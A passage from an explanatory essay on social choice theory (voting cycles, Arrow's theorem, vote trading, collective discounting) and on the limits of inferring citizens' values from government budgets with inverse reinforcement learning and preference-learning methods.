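The latest challenge comes from the political scientist Peter Enns, who discussed it with the statistician Andrew Gelman in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"* (2026). Gilens had looked separately at policies on which income groups differed. Enns argues that this restriction created a Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups vanishes when they are combined. Four invented policies show how this can happen:

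| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Across all four policies, support among the poor seems to make no difference, because the policies they like least and most, A and D, are equally likely to be adopted. But the affluent like A and B more than the poor do, and like C and D less. Within each pair, 20 points more support among the poor goes with a 10-point higher chance of adoption. Enns concludes that the data give no reason to think politicians ignore ordinary citizens.

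A government that listened only to the affluent could also have produced this table, because in every row the chance of adoption is half the support among the affluent plus 5 points. The poor seem to have influence within each pair because their support rises with that of the affluent. Resolving the paradox therefore weakens the evidence that the poor have no influence, but it does not prove that they have some.

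Enns grants that policies are more likely to become law when the affluent like them more than other groups do. Gelman thought this sounded close to the usual view that the rich have more power. Enns doubts this is a real advantage, since the pattern also holds for policies that most affluent people oppose, and says researchers have yet to explain it. Both agree that "affluent" in these studies means roughly the top fifth or tenth of earners. The surveys include too few millionaires to measure the influence of the very rich, who are most able to fund a campaign.

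### Asking people for a budget

These comparisons would be easier if researchers knew what budget citizens would choose. In one study, American students rearranged the whole federal budget on a computer, but this may be too much to ask of most people. Barnes, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021) used a simpler method. The British government sends taxpayers a yearly summary of how it spent their taxes. In 2018 the researchers showed people a version of that summary next to an alternative that changed three kinds of spending and sometimes the level of tax, and asked which they preferred. The alternative always balanced, so anyone who wanted more for hospitals had to accept a cut elsewhere or a higher tax bill.

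One person's answers reveal little, so the researchers combined many people's choices to estimate the average preferred amount for each category. Respondents wanted to spend more on most things, including pensions, education and health, and would accept a 7 percent rise in taxes to pay for it. They wanted cuts in only a few small areas, such as overseas aid and payments to the European Union. Younger people preferred lower spending than older people did on everything except overseas aid, EU payments and culture.

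The researchers then tested the result by offering the estimated budget to a new group of people. Their model predicted that 73 percent would prefer it to the government's existing budget, but only 58 percent did. The gap matters because the original respondents saw only choices about three categories, and the method relies on assumptions to get from those choices to a complete budget.

Respondents also didn't have to pay the amounts they named, and people tend to say they would pay more than they really would, so the 7 percent may be too high. The summary itself can affect the answers. *Tax preferences, fiscal transparency, and the meaning of welfare* (2017) found that these official summaries, which group a range of benefits under the unpopular label "welfare", can reduce support for public spending.

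For foreign aid, the experiment has an advantage over most American polls, because respondents could see how little of their tax went abroad. On average, they still wanted to cut aid. Britain was then spending about 0.7 percent of its national income on aid, a target that Parliament had written into law in 2015 and one of the highest shares among large economies. Spending alone would have made the British seem unusually generous to foreigners.

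## Do citizens who disagree share values that a budget could reveal?

An average budget, like the one the British researchers estimated, need not reflect values that citizens share. Suppose a country has no lobbies, its representatives vote exactly as their constituents would, and everyone knows what each policy achieves. If citizens still want different things, there may be no single set of values for the budget to reveal.

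### Three budgets that beat one another

A town is choosing between three school budgets: X ($120 million), Y ($90 million) and Z ($60 million). Its voters fall into three equal groups. One group always wants more spending on schools. Another prefers a moderate budget and dislikes high taxes. The third is parents who will pay for private schools unless the town's schools are excellent, so a middling budget is the worst result for them.

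| Group | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants more spending | X | Y | Z |
| Wants moderate spending | Y | Z | X |
| Wants excellent schools or low taxes | Z | X | Y |

Two of the three groups prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Every voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The French philosopher Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

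Suppose the town votes on two of the budgets and then puts the winner against the third. The result depends entirely on which pair comes first:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X | X against Z | Z |
| Y against Z | Y | Y against X | X |
| Z against X | Z | Z against Y | Y |

An AI system that saw only the final budget could conclude that the town wants to spend $60 million, $90 million or $120 million, depending on the order of the votes, even if a coin toss decided that order. Seeing all three head-to-head votes would not help the system find the town's social welfare function, because no formula can score X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X.

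The median voter theorem does not apply here, because the parents in the last group prefer both extremes to the middle.

If three voters each pick a ranking of three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle, or about 6 percent. The figure is about 9 percent for a very large electorate, and it rises with more options. But random rankings make every head-to-head vote close to a tie, so a slight shared leaning among voters can decide all of them consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that even small departures from randomness can make cycles much less likely.

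### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Another voting method might avoid the cycle. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method of combining people's rankings into a collective one could meet five conditions that sound modest:

- The method works whatever rankings people have.
- It always ranks the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
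- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no one person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no method can meet all five conditions if there are at least two people and more than two options. Head-to-head majority voting fails only the condition that forbids cycles. Other methods, such as the Borda count, fail different conditions. The Borda count gives each option points for its place in every voter's ranking. In the school example it produces a three-way tie, which seems sensible, but it breaks the rule about considering only two options at a time.

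The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example with three voters and four options. One voter ranks them ABCD and the other two rank them BACD. With four points for first place and one for last, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B from second place to last, A wins by 10 to 9, although no voter has changed their ranking of A against B. An AI system that used this method would need data on how people rank budgets that were never enacted, and its result would depend on which of those budgets it included.

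Arrow's theorem rules out any method of combining people's rankings that uses only those rankings, satisfies his other conditions and works for every possible population. It does not show that the citizens of a particular country lack a common ranking, or that legislatures cannot decide fairly. Majority voting works if opinions happen to follow a suitable pattern. Arrow insisted on covering every population because people have to choose a method before they know what the voters will want. The designers of a value learning system are in the same position.

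Even unanimous agreement can be poor evidence of shared values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. They agree to fight only because they disagree about who is likely to win. Similarly, every member of a legislature might vote for a research fund because each expects most of the money to go to their own district. Their votes would be poor evidence that they all value research.

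### Budgets with many lines

Cycles are harder to avoid when a budget has several lines. Suppose three districts of equal size share $90 million, and each representative votes for whichever split gives their own district more. Starting from an equal split, five majority votes can give almost everything to District A:

| Vote | District A | District B | District C | Who supports the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
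| Start | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million | |
| 1 | $45 million | $45 million | $0 | A and B |
| 2 | $60 million | $10 million | $20 million | A and C |
| 3 | $70 million | $15 million | $5 million | A and B |
| 4 | $80 million | $0 | $10 million | A and C |
| 5 | $88 million | $1 million | $1 million | A and B |

Districts B and C could then vote to restore the equal split, and the process could start again. If the process stopped after the fifth vote, an analyst who applied the logarithmic formula from the clinic example and assumed money was equally useful everywhere would give District A's residents 88 times the weight of anyone else. Yet the representatives had equal votes and served their districts faithfully.

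In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that when a budget has two or more spending lines, some sequence of majority votes will lead from any package to any other, unless the voters' favourite packages are arranged in an unusually symmetrical way. The theorem assumes that voters like a package less the further it is from their favourite, and that in each vote they choose the package they prefer without looking ahead. It does not show that legislatures follow such sequences.

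Real budgets are much steadier than this. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle explained the difference by the rules that limit what legislators can vote on. Suppose three parties of equal size want these budgets, in billions of dollars:

| Party | Defence | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 30 |
| Blue | 20 | 10 |
| Green | 30 | 20 |

If the legislature must vote on one line at a time, it will settle on the middle amount for each, which is $20 billion for defence and $20 billion for health. No change to a single line can then win a majority. But none of the parties asked for this budget, and a majority would replace it if the rules allowed a vote on both lines at once. Measured in a straight line, Blue and Green are each $10 billion away from it, but they would be only about $7 billion away from a budget with $25 billion for defence and $15 billion for health.

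A budget can be stable because the rules keep alternatives from coming to a vote, so its stability is not necessarily a sign of agreement. Aldrich and Shepsle (1997) write in *Explaining Institutional Change* that an institution's procedures often have "significant if not decisive effects" on what happens. The political scientist William Riker pointed out that legislators also choose the procedures. People who keep losing under one set of rules have a reason to change them, so a disagreement about spending can become a disagreement about procedure.

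### Majorities for an impossible package

As a group, voters can also give contradictory answers to separate questions. Suppose a third of citizens want to raise spending by borrowing, a third want to raise it through higher taxes, and a third want no change. If they vote on each question separately, a majority will support more spending, but majorities will also reject borrowing and higher taxes.

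| Citizens | Raise spending? | Keep taxes the same? | Keep the deficit the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Taxers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Savers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each group's plan adds up, but the majority's three answers do not. Nobody here wants something for nothing, though politicians often accuse voters of that when polls produce such a result.

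In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), the philosopher Philip Pettit calls this a discursive dilemma. He explains that a group can either follow its members' views on every question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule its members.

A government cannot satisfy all three majorities, because it has to borrow to cover any gap between spending and taxes. The order of decisions may determine which majority it overrules. If the legislature settles spending and taxes first, the deficit grows. If it settles taxes and the deficit first, spending stays the same. If it settles spending and the deficit first, taxes rise. In the first case, an observer would see growing debt and might conclude that citizens don't mind it, although two thirds of them do.

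Pettit gives an example in which a group's decision goes against the view of every member. Three employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for safety equipment. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each point, so if they vote point by point, the company will buy the equipment.

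The decisions can happen at different meetings. Pettit notes that a group that decides one issue at a time will eventually face a question that its earlier decisions have already settled. One legislature may promise pensions and another may cut taxes, and a later one then has to borrow, whatever its voters think of debt.

An AI system could avoid accepting contradictory positions by accepting only those held by more than two thirds of citizens. Three positions that cannot all be true cannot all pass that test, because at least one person would have to hold all three. But in the example none of the positions passes, so the system would learn nothing about spending, taxes or the deficit. *Social Choice Theory* describes the same trade-off in general terms, and Christian List and Pettit proved a theorem similar to Arrow's for groups that vote on connected questions.

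### How vote trading passes unpopular items

Legislators can also pass items that a majority opposes, without deceiving anyone. Suppose three representatives vote on foreign aid and farm support. The numbers show how much each representative's constituents would gain or lose, by their own values, on a scale that allows comparison between them:

| Representative | Foreign aid | Farm support | Both |
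|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| B | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| C | −2 | −2 | −4 |

In separate votes, each item loses by two to one. But A and B both do better if they support each other's item, so they agree to do so and both items pass. Someone who looked only at the budget would think that the constituents of most representatives wanted foreign aid, when only A's did.

One could defend the deal on the grounds that it lets people's strength of feeling count. The constituents who want aid gain 5 from it, and the others lose 4 in total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that total well-being is highest when each person's vote is weighted in proportion to what they have at stake. With such weights, aid would win by 5 to 4. But if the two gains were 3 instead of 5, A and B would still make the deal, since each would come out ahead by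 1, while C's constituents would lose 4. Weighted votes would then reject both items. The budget would be the same either way, so we can't tell from it whether the trade made the country better or worse off.

The deal is also unstable. C can offer to vote for farm support if B drops foreign aid. B's constituents would then gain 5 instead of 3, and C's would lose 2 instead of 4. But A and C prefer passing nothing to passing farm support alone, and A and B prefer passing both items to passing nothing. This is another majority cycle, so whether the country gives any foreign aid depends on where the bargaining stops.

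### Citizens who differ in patience

Budgets also spread costs and benefits over time, and citizens may disagree about how long to wait for benefits. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, how much a unit of well-being next year counts relative to one now. Suppose one citizen has a yearly discount factor of 0.5, another has 0.9, and the government weighs their views equally.

| Years from now | Impatient citizen | Patient citizen | Average | Average relative to the year before |
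|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Each citizen discounts the future at a constant yearly rate, but their average weight on the future drops by 30 percent in the first year and by only about 19 percent in the third. The impatient citizen gives the distant future so little weight that the average there mostly reflects the patient citizen's view.

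Now suppose a project can bring 10 units of well-being this year or 14 if the government waits a year. Averaged across the two citizens, the 14 units are worth 9.8 today, so the government takes the 10. If both dates were a year later, the 10 units would be worth 7.0 today and the 14 units 7.4, so the government would plan to wait. But when that year came, the values would again be 10 and 9.8, and the government would abandon its plan. Economists call this present bias. Neither citizen has it, since the impatient one would never wait and the patient one always would.

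Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that adding up the well-being of people with different discount factors always produces present bias. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the next three years get a half, a third and a quarter of the weight given to this year, a pattern that psychologists have often used to describe individual behaviour. A government that keeps promising to save next year may therefore look as if it represents people who lack self-control.

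Jackson and Yariv also tested how people choose for others. In a laboratory, participants decided between streams of payments for groups whose members had different discount factors. The decisions affected only others, so the experiment did not test participants' own patience. Three quarters of the participants showed present bias, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent over time.

Jackson and Yariv proved that the difficulty extends beyond adding up well-being. Any collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences and treats time consistently must follow one person's preferences alone. The proof applies when everyone shares the same stream of benefits, as they do with many public services. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem, because it can produce cycles between plans for the future.

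Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal reply in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that this result combines two requirements. They argue that a group can keep to its plans if it does not insist on judging the future in the same way every year. In the example, the government could keep using the weights it calculated at the start. A year later, it would value the following year at 0.53 divided by 0.70, or about 0.76, so it would keep to its plan and wait for the 14 units.

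This consistency gives the patient citizen's view more weight over time, 64 percent after one year and more than 99 percent after ten. Starting afresh each year keeps the two citizens equal, but the society then breaks its earlier plans. According to Millner and Heal, the preferences people reveal through their choices can't settle which approach a society should prefer.

### Is there a popular will?

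Riker drew the most sceptical conclusion from such results in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). He argued that the outcome of a vote depends on the method and the agenda as well as on what people want, and that outsiders usually can't tell how much each contributed. He thought that elections were still useful for removing bad leaders, but that their results had no meaning as an expression of the popular will.

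The voting method can matter even without a cycle. Suppose 34 percent of voters rank three budgets XYZ from best to worst, 33 percent rank them YZX, and 33 percent rank them ZYX. If everyone votes only for their favourite, X wins, although the other 66 percent rank it last. Y would beat either of the others in a head-to-head vote. An analyst who knows the voting method can allow for this, so Riker's argument is most damaging when nobody recorded the alternatives.

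Shepsle (1992) similarly argued that Congress is a "they", not an "it", so looking for its intention makes no sense. In *Inside Congress's Mind*, Manning (2015) shows that rival schools of legal interpretation all start from the idea that a complex body with many members has no actual intention on the difficult questions that reach the courts. Legislators may still share intentions on easy questions. Those who vote for food aid presumably all intend to send food abroad. But what welfare weight to put on a foreigner's well-being is a difficult question, and few of them are likely to have considered it.

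The political scientist Gerry Mackie defended the idea of a popular will in *Democracy Defended* (2003). Mackie re-examined the historical votes that Riker had presented as cycles and argued that the evidence for most of them was weak. If cycles are rare, some option usually beats every other, and a good voting method can find it. Mackie also challenged Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options must ignore all others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the 2000 US presidential election, where that condition would exclude voters' opinions of Ralph Nader from a comparison of Al Gore and George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot.

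Mackie's reply is convincing for questions with one main dimension, such as whether to spend more or less on schools. Discussion may create such a dimension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments that compared people's rankings before and after they deliberated, and the results fit this idea. The reply is weaker when groups compete for shares of a fixed sum. With three groups, for example, two can always vote to divide the third's share between them, though a sense of fairness may stop them.

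List and Pettit offer a different reply to the idea that a legislature is only a "they". A group that checks its decisions against one another, and revises them when they conflict, can hold consistent views and act on them over time. They argue that such a group is an agent in its own right. But being an agent does not make the group's aims a summary of its members' values. Pettit describes the group's way of thinking as "starkly discontinuous" with that of its members, as with the company that bought safety equipment against everyone's wishes.

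If List and Pettit are right, a budget could be evidence of what a state is trying to do but still a poor guide to what its citizens value. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, dispute their account, arguing that the axioms behind it can't naturally be read as a description. It also seems doubtful that the account fits legislatures, since one that votes for more spending and lower taxes can borrow instead of resolving the conflict.

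### Comparing one person's gain with another's

The economists John Harsanyi and Amartya Sen offered a way out of Arrow's result that does not depend on cycles being rare. Arrow allowed only rankings, which leave out how much better one option is than another for each person. Suppose we could measure the well-being of the three groups in the school example:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants more spending | 10 | 6 | 2 |
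| Wants moderate spending | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Wants excellent schools or low taxes | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| Worst-off group | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The rankings are the same as before, but the cycle is gone. A town should choose X if it wants the highest total well-being, and Z if it wants to do the best it can for the worst-off group.

These answers depend on using the same scale for everyone. If the group that wants moderate spending really feels every gain ten times as strongly as the table shows, its row becomes 10, 40 and 30, and Y has the highest total, even though everyone would still rank the options and vote the same way. Sen proved that knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another is not enough to escape Arrow's result unless we can also compare those strengths, or levels of well-being, between people.

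Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a society should rank policies by a weighted sum of its members' well-being. He assumed that each person, and society as a whole, follows standard rules for choosing under risk, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. His result supports the kind of formula economists use to calculate welfare weights, but it doesn't determine what those weights should be.

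To rank budgets by comparing groups' well-being, an AI system would need to know how much each group gains or loses under every budget it compares, including budgets that no legislature passed. It would need a common scale for those gains and losses to add them up, or for the groups' levels of well-being to find the worst off. It would also need a moral reason for prioritizing the total, the worst off or some mixture of the two, which it couldn't get from measurement.

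Data on well-being are easier to get under some definitions than others. Income, health and schooling are fairly easy to compare, while private feelings are not. Measuring well-being by how far people get what they want creates another difficulty, because some people want more expensive things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether it is fair to treat someone satisfied with cheap food as equally well off as someone satisfied only by caviar.

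Surveys that ask people to grade policies may need less information. If everyone rates each budget from "excellent" to "terrible", we can rank the budgets by their middle grades without creating a cycle. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that grades allow possibilities his theorem had left out. But people must mean the same thing by each grade. If some call a budget "terrible" when they are mildly annoyed and others only when they can't feed their children, the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies.

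Spending records contain neither grades nor comparable measures of well-being. A system that got such measures elsewhere, and had a moral rule for combining them, could work out which budget was best for citizens without knowing which one their legislature passed.

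## What would an AI system learn from spending data?

Inverse reinforcement learning, like the inverse-optimum method, is a way to infer goals from choices. It suits legislatures better because it usually allows for some mistakes in those choices. But it has identification problems of its own, which researchers have studied since the late 1990s.

### Budgets as imperfect choices

A common starting assumption is that a legislature is more likely to pass a budget if that budget has a higher score:

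P(x) = e^(β × W(x)) / Σ e^(β × W(y))

Here x is one budget, and P(x) is the probability that the legislature passes it. W is the unknown social welfare function, so W(x) is the budget's score. The sum covers every budget y that the legislature could have passed, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how reliably the legislature picks higher-scoring budgets. When two budgets' scores differ by 1, it picks the better one half the time if β is 0, 73 percent of the time if β is 1, and 95 percent of the time if β is 3. The AI system looks for the W that makes the actual budgets most probable. Björkegren and colleagues used a formula of this kind for their ranking of Mexican households.

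Spending data reveal only the product of β, how carefully a government pursues its values, and W, the values themselves. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a general agent, changing β has exactly the same effect on behavior as rescaling the agent's goals. So the system can't tell strong values pursued carelessly from mild values pursued with care.

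The formula allows for random mistakes but not for the effects of politics. Random mistakes would vary from year to year, but the school board that could get a middle voter who wanted $100 million to approve $140 million would get the higher amount every year. Each extra year of data would therefore make the system more confident in an incorrect estimate of what voters want.

To avoid this error, the designers need to model the political process that turns values into a budget. They can replace P(x) with P(x | W, D), the probability of a budget given what citizens value, W, and the decision procedure, D. D would describe who votes, who writes the proposal, what happens if it fails and who lobbies. Most existing methods have a much simpler D. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that these methods use one of three standard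 models of behaviour, all of which roughly assume that people do what is best for their goals, with some noise. These models will therefore be wrong in most real situations.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Even if a government never made mistakes, an AI system couldn't be sure of its goal from its spending. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described every goal for which a given way of behaving is the best possible. These always include a goal that gives every outcome the same score, because under that goal all behavior is equally good.

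The formula with β rules out that goal, which would make all budgets equally likely, because real budgets resemble one another from year to year. But more plausible goals can still explain the same spending. A council may fund clinics because it cares about patients or because it wants jobs for nurses. As long as clinics provide both in fixed proportion, the two goals lead to the same budget. They would lead to different budgets if new equipment let one nurse do the work of five. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved more generally that, for agents that follow a formula like the one above, watching the same agent in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience, can be enough to identify its goal.

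Their proof needs to know how the agent makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the observer doesn't know. They call the rule that turns a goal into behaviour a planner, and they show that any goal at all can explain any behaviour if the observer is free to choose the planner. Applied to a government, three of their explanations look like this:

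| The government's goal | How it decides | What an AI system that wanted to help would do |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the budget it passed | It always gets what it wants | Pass the same budget again |
| Anything except that budget | It always picks what it likes least | Pass a different budget |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed rule, whatever its goal | Anything |

All three are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude them. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. A realistic explanation would contain citizens' values and a description of elections, lobbies and habits. Together these generate the budgets, so a program that produces the realistic explanation can also produce the budgets. A few more lines can then turn the budgets into any row of the table. The absurd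 explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

A few lines of code can also reverse both a goal and its planner. If a realistic explanation is that a country wants to help the poor and is fairly good at it, the reversed explanation is that the country wants to hurt the poor and is equally bad at it. Both explanations fit every budget and are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that the realistic explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify how strong each bias is. Their result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is a single symbol. But more data would not solve the problem, because the argument already assumes that the observer can predict the agent's behaviour perfectly.

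They conclude that the system needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People constantly make such assumptions about one another and often agree, but they agree less about governments. When a lobby wins a subsidy, one observer sees a failure of democracy and another sees a proper allowance for how strongly some people feel. Each observer would give the system a different D, so it would infer different values from the same subsidy.

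### Modelling the mistakes

One reply is that many mistakes are well known, so an AI system could account for them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. This works because the researchers decide in advance which biases to look for. For budgets, the list could include the habit of starting from last year's figures, or the power of whoever writes the proposal. Any bias left off the list would still end up in the inferred values.

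A system could instead learn the biases from examples. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to predict goals directly from behaviour, however flawed that behaviour is. This training needs examples in which the goal is already known. Researchers can create them by assigning goals to volunteers in a laboratory, but they can't assign values to a country. They could assign payoffs to the members of a small committee and train the system on its decisions, but they would have to assume that parliaments make the same mistakes as committees.

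The harm from a wrong model of behaviour depends on the kind of error. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites a proof by Skalse and Abate that a wrong model almost always leads to a wrong goal. It also cites a 2023 result that, in some settings, even tiny errors in the model can cause almost unlimited errors in the goal. The system gives no warning when this happens. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that it still finds a well-defined goal, which may not be the agent's real one.

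*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is more reassuring about the case where an agent behaves as if it had a goal close to its real one. If the only error is in β, the agent's shortfall from its real goal grows with the square of the error, so small errors do little damage. This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because the paper assumes the closeness that, according to the 2023 result, one can't count on. Misjudging how careful a legislature is might be fairly harmless, but overlooking a large group that doesn't vote could put the inferred goal far from what citizens want.

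### Concern or turnout?

Suppose a town spends 70 percent of its budget on clinics and 30 percent on schools. Half of its adults are retired and care only about clinics. The other half are parents who care only about schools. The council counts every voter equally and ignores people who don't vote. If benefits follow the logarithmic formula from the clinic example, the best split for the council is:

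clinics / schools = (retired people's concern × their turnout) / (parents' concern × their turnout)

Concern here means how much well-being a person gains when spending on their service rises by a given percentage. At least two accounts fit the budget:

| | Equal concern | Equal turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Concern, retired people to parents | 50 to 50 | 70 to 30 |
| Turnout, retired people to parents | 70 to 30 | 50 to 50 |
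| Spending, clinics to schools | 70 to 30 | 70 to 30 |
| Spending if everyone votes | 50 to 50 | 70 to 30 |

An AI system designed to serve all residents equally would split the money evenly if the first account were true and 70 to 30 if the second were. A century of identical budgets would not help it decide between the two accounts, but the next few budgets might if the town made voting compulsory and everyone complied.

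Records of who voted would help, but the system would also need to know how much votes influence the council. Let r stand for this influence, and raise the ratio of turnouts in the formula to the power r. The council serves people in proportion to their votes when r is 1, and serves everyone equally, whether or not they vote, when r is 0. If the records show that turnout was 70 to 30, an r of 1 implies equal concern, and an r of 0 implies that concern was 70 to 30.

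Now suppose that compulsory voting moves the budget to 60 percent for clinics and 40 percent for schools. Turnout is equal, so the remaining difference must come from concern, which is 60 to 40. The old budget then gives r:

7/3 = (6/4) × (7/3)^r, so r ≈ 0.52

A single change in turnout was enough to work out both unknowns, which is why Brazil's voting machines and the other changes in who could vote are such valuable data. We still have to make an assumption about D, that spending follows this formula. The inference would also fail if the new voting law came with a publicity campaign that made retired people care more about schools.

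Such changes are rare, and an AI system would have few budgets to learn from. The OECD's donor committee has 34 members, so 50 years of records would contain at most 1,700 annual aid budgets, most of them nearly the same as the previous year's. By contrast, PROGRESA's single ranking allowed millions of comparisons.

A more realistic model would also have many more unknowns. With ten groups of citizens and ten spending lines, each group has nine relative levels of concern, and there are nine relative levels of influence between the groups, which makes 99 unknowns. Each budget supplies only nine ratios, so the system would need at least 11 budgets, each from a different political situation. If the electorate changed substantially once every 25 years, collecting them would take about 250 years, and the citizens' values would have to stay the same throughout.

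Combining data from many countries would help the system learn faster, but only if the countries had something in common. The system could assume that they share values and differ in their politics, or the reverse. It could not tell from their budgets alone which assumption was right.

### When everyone's benefits are known

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, studied a much easier version of the problem. Their system knows how much every person would gain from every option. It also sees either a policymaker's numerical rating of each option or, more realistically, which of two options the policymaker chose. It has to learn how the policymaker combines people's gains. The candidates all have this form:

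M = (Σ wᵢ × uᵢ^p)^(1/p)

Here uᵢ is the benefit to person i, wᵢ is that person's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The number p sets how much the policymaker minds inequality. If p is 1, M is the ordinary weighted average. As p falls, people with small benefits count for more, and in the extreme case only the worst-off person matters.

Suppose a policymaker who weights two people equally must choose between giving them benefits of 9 and 1 or giving them 4 each. The unequal option has the higher average, 5 compared with 4. With a p of 0.5 the two options tie, because ((3 + 1) / 2)² is also 4. The policymaker's p is therefore above 0.5 if they choose the unequal option and below 0.5 if they choose the equal one. More choices narrow the range.

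If the weights are unknown, the first choice could also come from a policymaker who dislikes inequality but favours the person who gets 9. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the system can still predict new choices almost as well as the best formula of this form. The number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the population, d, if the weights are known, and in proportion to d × log d if they are not. If random errors mislabel a quarter of the choices, the system needs about four times as many examples, and if they mislabel 40 percent, it needs about 25 times as many.

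For 100 million citizens with unknown weights, d × log d is about 2.7 billion (using base-2 logarithms), and Pardeshi and colleagues say that their method could take too many resources to be practical at this scale. An analyst could instead sort citizens into 20 groups, which makes the problem far smaller but assumes that everyone in a group gains equally.

The tests used data on a food charity in the United States. Earlier researchers had estimated how 18 people connected with it, including donors, volunteers and staff, would rate hundreds of organisations that might receive a donation. Pardeshi and colleagues took these ratings as the benefits. They invented a policymaker, chose its p and weights, and checked whether the system could recover those values from noisy decisions. Its estimates improved with more data and less noise, though p was harder to estimate when it was negative and the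 system saw only choices between pairs. The tests show that the method works when a policymaker follows such a formula, but not whether any real policymaker does.

The guarantee also concerns predictions, and a formula can predict a government's choices well without showing what citizens value. Pardeshi and colleagues describe each weight as the person's "impact" on the decision-making process. In the town with clinics and schools, that impact combines concern with turnout. They suggest their restricted family of formulas reduces the risk of imitating a policymaker with a wrong model. The family excludes some strange ways of combining people's benefits, but it would still fit a government that gave extra weight to campaign donors.

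### People with hidden differences

When developers train chatbots, they already combine the preferences of people who disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a model learns from them to score answers, and the chatbot learns to produce answers with high scores. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the effects of hidden context, which is information that affects the comparisons but is missing from the data, such as who made them.

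One example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from poor families. The data don't record users' incomes, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less, and poor students miss information they badly need.

If 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of well-being when the chatbot mentions the grants, and the poor students, who are the other 20 percent, gain 20, the average user gains 3.2 units. If the poor students gained only 2 units, the average user would lose 0.4. The comparisons would be the same in both cases, with four out of five against mentioning the grants. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when context is hidden, no method can always recover the ranking by average well-being from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

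They also find that the standard method instead ranks options by the Borda count, a voting method that fails Arrow's conditions. So a developer who fits a model to the data has chosen a voting rule, perhaps without knowing it. One weakness of this rule is that people may get a better result by misreporting what they want.

Hidden context is at least partly detectable. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to give each answer a range of scores instead of one. People had judged half of the pairs in the training data by how helpful the answers were and the other half by how harmless they were. The text of the answers explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for a model trained only on the helpfulness judgments, 77 percent for one trained only on the harmlessness judgments, and 53 percent for one trained on both. The last model had no labels showing which standard applied to each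 pair, but the lower figure showed that its data lacked something that affected the judgments.

A similar model of budgets might find an unusually wide range of scores for foreign aid. That would suggest disagreement, or bargains that vary from year to year, but it would not show who disagreed or what they wanted. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) learns a separate set of preferences for each party, then combines them with a formula that the designer picks, such as the total or the result for the worst-off party. This separates the statistical question of what each party prefers from the moral question of how to combine those preferences. The method needs data that record which party made each choice, such as roll-call votes, and budget totals lack this information.

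### How language models trade off lives

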